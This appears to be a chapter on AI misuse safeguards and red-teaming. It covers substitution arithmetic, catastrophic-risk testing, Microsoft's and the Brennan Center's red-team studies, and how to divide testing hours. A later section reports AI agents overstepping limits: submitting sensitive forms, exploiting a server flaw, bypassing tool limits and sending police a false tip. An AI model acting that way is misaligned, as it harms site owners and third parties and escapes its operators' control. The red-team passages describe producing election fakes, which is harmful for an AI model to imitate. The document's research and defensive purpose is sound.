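The net harm a safeguard avoids is *B*(1 − *dh*), where *B* is the harm removed from the blocked route, *d* is the share of activity that moves to a substitute, and *h* is the harm per unit of that activity relative to before. Suppose *B* is 100 and *d* is 0.6. If the substitute is half as harmful, *h* is 0.5 and the safeguard avoids 70 units of harm. If the substitute is twice as harmful, *h* is 2 and the safeguard adds 20 units of harm, as can happen when people move to a deadlier drug. The safeguard breaks even when *dh* equals 1, so when *d* is 0.6, the substitute would have to be about 1.67 times as harmful.

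If people may move to several substitutes, the analyst adds up *dh* for each. Suppose that 40 per cent of the activity moves to a route one-fifth as harmful and 20 per cent moves to one twice as harmful. The total is 0.08 + 0.4, or 0.48, so the safeguard avoids 52 per cent of the original harm. The smaller group causes most of the remaining harm, which is why the list of substitutes should include dangerous ones that few people would use.

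The formula describes one moment. It leaves out any diffusion of benefits, which would make the safeguard look better, and any later improvement in the substitute funded by its new customers, which would make the safeguard look worse. An analyst who expects either effect should calculate the result separately for the first year and for later years.

### Why "they would only switch" is a weak argument

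A safeguard reduces harm unless *dh* reaches 1. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, that happens only when all of the activity moves and the substitute is just as harmful. People often dismiss a safeguard on the grounds that anyone it stops will use something else, but research on ordinary crime found displacement in only a minority of the cases examined.

Blocking a route can greatly reduce harm even if everyone switches to another. If every gang in the invented example moves from text to voice, *d* is 1. Each gang then finds two victims a week instead of ten, so *h* is 0.2 and the victims' losses fall by 80 per cent. People usually chose the blocked route because it suited them best, so the next best one will often be slower or less productive. But harm may not fall, because a substitute can be worse for both the user and everyone else.

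The argument is stronger when an equally good substitute is free and easy to find, and when the safeguard also blocks a lot of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between harm prevented and benefit lost the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Suppose a chatbot gets one harmful request for every 100 legitimate ones, and each harmful request does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. A filter blocks 80 per cent of the harmful requests and 4 per cent of the legitimate ones. For every 100 legitimate requests, it prevents harm equal to the benefit of 40 legitimate requests and loses the benefit of 4.

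If 60 per cent of the prevented harm returns by other routes, the filter still prevents 16 units of harm, while legitimate users lose 4. It stops being worthwhile only when more than 90 per cent returns. Anyone who assumes that criminals will easily find another tool should assume the same about legitimate users such as students and office workers, who can also switch and so may lose less than 4.

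The argument can also mislead a whole industry. Imagine ten companies with equally good image generators. Each can truthfully say that a safeguard on its own product would achieve little, because users would go to the other nine. If all ten reason this way, none will add a safeguard. Moonshot ran into this problem when it tried to limit its model's hacking skills, because a rival's model remained available. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one company's decision, but a regulator should also estimate what would happen if every company adopted the safeguard.

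### Harms with no record to consult

Costs and past use are poor guides to catastrophes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for such harms before they have clear evidence that AI has the necessary capabilities. Developers can reasonably wait to see which route people take to produce spam, but not which route they take to build a weapon that could kill a million people.

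A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 30 years, the chance of one could still be as high as about 10 per cent a year. Even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people means an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Comparing costs doesn't remove this risk, because it predicts what most people will do, and a catastrophe may take only one group with unusual aims.

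For these harms, a developer should guard the forecast route even if nobody appears to be using it and an easier one exists. Considering substitutes still helps the developer decide what else to guard. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers altered a drug-discovery program in 2021 to look for toxic molecules. Running on a six-year-old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

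To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, someone still has to make the substance and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to restrict access to such programs, but they think measures outside AI probably matter more. For instance, companies that make chemicals to order could screen their orders, which would also catch a customer who had found a toxin in an old textbook. Anderljung and Hazell accept that some people might get round the restrictions by training their own models, but argue that reducing the number of people who can cause such harm is still worthwhile.

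The exception for catastrophes needs limits, or anyone could use it to protect a favourite scenario from evidence. Shah and colleagues prioritise risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and leave more speculative risks to later research. They also expect threat modelling to produce realistic descriptions of the most plausible paths to harm. A scenario should therefore qualify only if someone can describe each step from the AI system to the disaster and identify which steps people cannot already manage without the system.

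Evidence can still change how strict the protection is. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve access to information about biological attacks compared with the internet. Those findings were a reason not to panic about the models of that time, but they are weak evidence about much more capable successors. Developers need to repeat the comparison for each major model. While the answer is uncertain, they can limit how much the protection hinders science by letting vetted researchers apply for access.

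## Deciding what a red team should test

A threat model usually lists more routes to harm than a red team has time to test. Many teams narrow the work by choosing one model, a list of outputs it should never produce, and a group of experts who try to make it produce them. Testers can repeat this on the next model and compare the results. The method also suits outputs that are dangerous no matter who asks for them, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

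But a test of this kind would have missed much of the harm in the AI cases. Grok's image editing spread abuse because X had put it next to other people's photographs, and the talking teddy bear was risky because a small child might be using it. The people who confided in ChatGPT were not attackers and mostly asked for nothing forbidden. The Russian operators behind the Latin American research centre mainly wanted help with reports to their superiors, and no list of forbidden outputs would include such reports.

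In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the research and recent industry exercises and found that basic questions about what red-teaming means were still open. They think red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a bank of questions for teams to answer about each exercise. At a minimum, a company that says it has done red-teaming should also say which product, users and harms it had in mind.

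### How Microsoft's testers set their scope

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting with the possible damage and working back to how someone might cause it. To choose what to test, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, and a mistake in a summary could do far more damage than one in a story.

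The team does not assume that the user is hostile, and in some operations testers posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and explain how each answer could affect the user. The team thinks a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. That seems right, since there are more ordinary users and they have no reason to be on their guard.

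Some of the problems had little to do with AI. One video-processing application used an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw. Testing the model alone would not have found this flaw.

Microsoft's testers also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which means putting a fixed set of questions to several models and comparing the scores. A benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined, whereas a red team can look for new ones. Testers can then add what the red team finds to the next benchmark.

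This approach is much broader than a list of forbidden outputs, but it still starts with a product, so testers learn little from it about substitutes. In one operation, the testers connected a language model to speech software to show how someone could automate a scam call. The demonstration is evidence that scammers could use this method, but not that a gang would prefer it to the callers it already employs. The testers say that the goal of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. To judge whether an attack is worth it, a team also has to know what the attacker's other options cost.

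### The Brennan Center's election tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how popular AI products handle false claims about American elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study and an October re-run of its image tests.

| What the researchers did | What they found |
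|---|---|
| Posed as believers and put false election claims to six chatbots | All six rejected the claims, even when pressed |
| Asked AI tools for fake images, video and audio about elections | Every tool produced some convincing fakes |
| Showed the fakes to chatbots and asked if they were real | Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made |
| Repeated the image requests in October | OpenAI's tool improved, Google's and Meta's got worse, and the rest changed little |

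The first result surprised Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study. In Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), he says he had feared chatbots would become a new source of conspiracy theories, because they tend to agree with people who push them. Half the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, but the route he had feared was largely closed, at least for the familiar claims the researchers tried. A red team should publish results like this too, because they free up time to test other routes.

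The second result shows that a different forecast route is open. All the tools would make at least some of the fakes, which included a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. The researchers also asked chatbots to write 100 requests for such fakes. Most refused because doing so would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them.

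Tests like this are good at exposing uneven safeguards. In the first round, the faster version of ChatGPT helped with a fake government memo in a way that the slower version refused to. By October, the slower version refused the request outright and the faster one produced only a cartoon. A company that tested just one version would have missed the gap.

It is harder to tell whether a tool has become more or less safe. Meta's tool refused in April to make a fake executive order restricting postal voting, then made one in October. Its safeguards may have weakened, but image generators do not respond the same way every time. If a tool refuses a request half the time, two attempts will produce a refusal and then a fake in a quarter of cases, even if nothing has changed. Microsoft's testers sent each prompt 50 times when they checked an image generator for gender bias. Even 50 refusals in a row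 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported a similar test before the 2024 election. Its researchers tried 40 prompts on four image tools and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. Yet few deceptive AI fakes were found that year, and cheap fakes were far more common. The test showed that the tools would make such images, but it was a poor guide to how many people would use them that way.

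EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that the Brennan tests do not measure how many voters saw a fake or whether it influenced them. The tests also do not compare AI with other ways of making fakes. Anyone with a word processor can forge a memo, so the researchers could have asked volunteers to make the same memo without AI and compared how long it took.

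The fakes the researchers requested also differed from the openly sponsored ads that attracted most of the known spending on AI media in the midterms. A campaign that wants to attribute invented quotes to an opponent doesn't need a forged memo. The tests were a sensible check on false evidence of fraud, but a company that passed them could still have had a serious problem with attack ads.

The same EconoTimes article describes a count that comes closer to measuring the harm. By 26 October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. NewsGuard did not establish how many of the claims involved AI. Sorting them by method would have shown whether the fakes in the Brennan tests resembled what voters were seeing.

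### Starting from the outcome

A team that starts from the outcome would test whether the product could help convince voters of a false story about fraud, and also whether it would draw a stuffed ballot box. The team would list the steps someone might take to spread the story and check which of them the product makes easier. Many of those steps, such as translating a post, are harmless in themselves, and refusing them would deny help to thousands of legitimate users in order to inconvenience a few propagandists.

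For these steps, the red team should test whether the company can detect the operation. Some staff could run a mock influence campaign through ordinary accounts for a month, while others do similar work for an honest research institute. The company's investigators would then try to tell the two apart. If they couldn't, the company would know it needed other evidence, such as shared payment details or tips from social networks.

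### Testing each form factor

The red team should test each finished product, even if it has already tested the model inside. A product that comes with photographs already loaded, or that posts its output in public, needs different tests from a private chat window. So does one that remembers earlier conversations or that children are likely to use. When a company moves an existing image editor into a social network, the red team should treat the editor as a new product.

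Red teams also need some warning of which form factors are coming. Regular surveys of agent tools, the add-ons that let an AI agent work with other software by, for instance, reading files or sending email, could provide it. A 2026 study covered 177,000 of these tools. If researchers repeated such a survey every few months, they could see which kinds of tool were multiplying and which new ones could move money or contact strangers. The number of tools is only a rough guide, because many may have hardly any users, but it could help a red team choose which products to test next before anyone reports harm.

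### Choosing the users

Expert attackers are the right testers for a product that skilled criminals might use, but they are a poor guide to what beginners can do, as the crime forums showed. A team could give 50 untrained people and 50 experts the same goal and an hour to reach it. If 40 experts succeed and only two beginners do, the product mainly helps people who already have the skill. If 30 beginners succeed, far more people could become a threat.

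A red team should also test requests from people who mean no harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety tests can cover well-meant requests with a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The company says each test should measure whether the model did the right thing. That is a better standard than whether it refused, because refusing to discuss a dose could also hurt someone.

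The choice of languages to test also matters. Microsoft's team tested a family of small models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. The team did not know whether it would carry over as well to languages with much less written material online.

### Adding the complements

A red team that tests a product in isolation may underestimate what people could do with it if they already have everything else they need. Testers should therefore start with the other resources a real misuser would have, which might include established social media accounts and a list of editors for an influence campaign, or stolen phone numbers for a fraud.

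Other companies' models are complements too. By October 2025, a growing number of the misusers OpenAI had caught appeared to be combining several models. Each company may then see only one part of the work, and that part may look innocent. Ahmed reports a case in the Brennan tests where one company's safeguard failed to prevent a fake once the testers also used a second company's product. Either company might have missed this if it had tested alone. Two or more companies could run a joint exercise in which one team uses all their products for a mock operation and each company records what it could have noticed.

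### Harm that nobody asked for

Even a wide search for misuse will miss harm that no user wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its model Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites and servers. In some cases it submitted a sensitive form, and in others it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also reached restricted data and got round limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

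In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Still, a false tip could waste detectives' time or upset a victim's family. These cases show that testing itself can cause harm. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

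Red teams should give agents ordinary errands as well as malicious ones, and watch how the agents respond to a form, a warning or a locked page. Copies of websites are safer for this than real ones, but a copy may be less realistic, and an agent may behave differently in a test.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked for such a difference at OpenAI by comparing how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect the reverse. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results in opposite directions. This suggests that some agents failed because they misunderstood what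 the test was for.

A company that relied on those test scores would have overestimated how dangerous its agents were, and might have spent time fixing the wrong problem. Another kind of test could underestimate the danger. Comparing test results with records of real use is the best way to find out which error a test makes. OpenAI is starting to do this regularly.

### Dividing 400 hours

No team can do everything suggested so far, so it has to choose. For example, a hypothetical company is about to add an image editor to its messaging app. It is most worried about faked political photographs, but it has also listed eight other routes to harm, including sexual images of classmates, false insurance claims and forged receipts. The red team has 400 hours. It can spend them all on political fakes, or 200 on those and 25 on each of the other routes.

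Suppose that each route has one serious flaw and that the company fixes any flaw the team finds. If it takes *T* hours on average to find the flaw, the chance of finding it within *t* hours is roughly:

$$1 - e^{-t/T}$$

The first hours on a route are therefore worth more than later ones. If *T* is 100, the team has a 98 per cent chance of finding the flaw in political fakes after 400 hours and an 86 per cent chance after 200. If it splits the other 200 hours equally among the eight other routes, it has a 22 per cent chance of finding the flaw in each, and so expects to find about 1.8 of those flaws.

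Spreading the hours is better only if the other routes are harmful enough. The last column of the table shows how much harm each of them must cause, compared with the main route.

| Average time to find a flaw | Main route, 400 hours | Main route, 200 hours | Each other route, 25 hours | Spread the hours if each other route is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours on every route | 98% | 86% | 22% | 7% as harmful |
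| 400 hours on the main route, 100 on the others | 63% | 39% | 22% | 13% as harmful |
| 400 hours on every route | 63% | 39% | 6% | 49% as harmful |

Spreading testing hours across several routes is usually better when flaws are easy to find and the company isn't sure which route people will take. Most of the surprises in the AI cases were of this kind. For example, it didn't take 400 hours to discover that Grok would undress people in photographs.

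Concentrating the hours is better when the main route is much more harmful than the others, or when a short test would find almost nothing. Long preparation can also favour concentrating them. If the team needs 20 hours to prepare for each route, only five of the 25 hours are left for testing. In the first row, spreading the hours would then be better only if each of the other routes were at least 37 per cent as harmful as the main one, instead of 7 per cent.

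Estimates of the harm from each route should account for substitution, so a red team should spend fewer hours on a route that people could easily replace with an equally harmful one.

The team could spend 25 hours on each of the nine routes, 225 in total, and then decide where to use the remaining 175. A route where testers found a serious problem on the first afternoon probably has others.

### When to test one route in depth

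Concentrating on one route is most justified when the harm is so severe that even a small chance of it is unacceptable, because the company then needs to be able to trust a clean result. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw that takes 100 hours on average to find. If 25 hours of testing find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to 44 per cent. If 400 hours find nothing, it falls to about 2 per cent. If the flaw takes 400 hours on average to find, the chance is still 27 per cent after a clean 400-hour test.

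Testing for severe risks also requires specialists, who are scarce. Microsoft's team found that a language model could judge whether a response contained hate speech, but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer should not spend their time checking forged receipts, because the people who usually check receipts cannot do the biologists' work.

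A company should therefore budget time for catastrophic risks separately from the 400 hours it spends on everyday harms. If both shared the same hours, one would tend to take all the time. An analyst who multiplied each harm by its probability might spend all of it on catastrophic risks, while a manager who looked at last year's complaints might spend it all on everyday harms. The team can rule out some models quickly, since a small model with only basic knowledge of biology may not need a specialist's attention.

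A red team can study one harm in depth and still test the product broadly. A specialist can spend 400 hours on one catastrophic outcome, for example, and test several versions of the model with all the tools a real attacker might connect to it.

### What to watch after release

Some routes to harm become visible only when millions of people use the product. Companies already monitor for the misuse they expect. They should also read a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and sort them by what the user was trying to do. In a sample of 10,000, a use that accounts for one conversation in 1,000 should turn up about ten times, even if nobody had thought to look for it. A use that accounts for one in a million has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing, so rare and severe misuse still needs its own detectors.

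This kind of reading intrudes on users' privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to see. Automated sorting reduces the intrusion, though staff would still have to check some of the results.

Product records also leave out most of the people who get hurt. Someone whose classmate has made a sexual image of her may never have used the product, so she needs an easy way to report the image. The company needs to count such reports by the method used to make the image. It also needs a record of what its agents did on other people's systems, including actions that no user requested. Where possible, it should track what people do after a refusal or a ban.

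Outsiders can see things the company can't, such as the same campaign appearing on several platforms. But according to EconoTimes, ISD found that social media platforms disclose little about how they test their AI features and give researchers little or no access to them. Labels on AI-made images could help outsiders trace a fake, and California now requires them, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for them.

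Developers of open-weight models have the least information about how their models are used once people have downloaded them. They should do more of their testing before release, and afterwards watch the forums and marketplaces where people share adapted versions.

Monitoring helps a red team little unless it changes what the team tests. Before launch, the company with the image editor could decide to test any unlisted harmful use for 25 hours within two weeks of finding it in more than one in 1,000 sampled conversations. If the use could seriously hurt someone, a single credible report should be enough to trigger testing.
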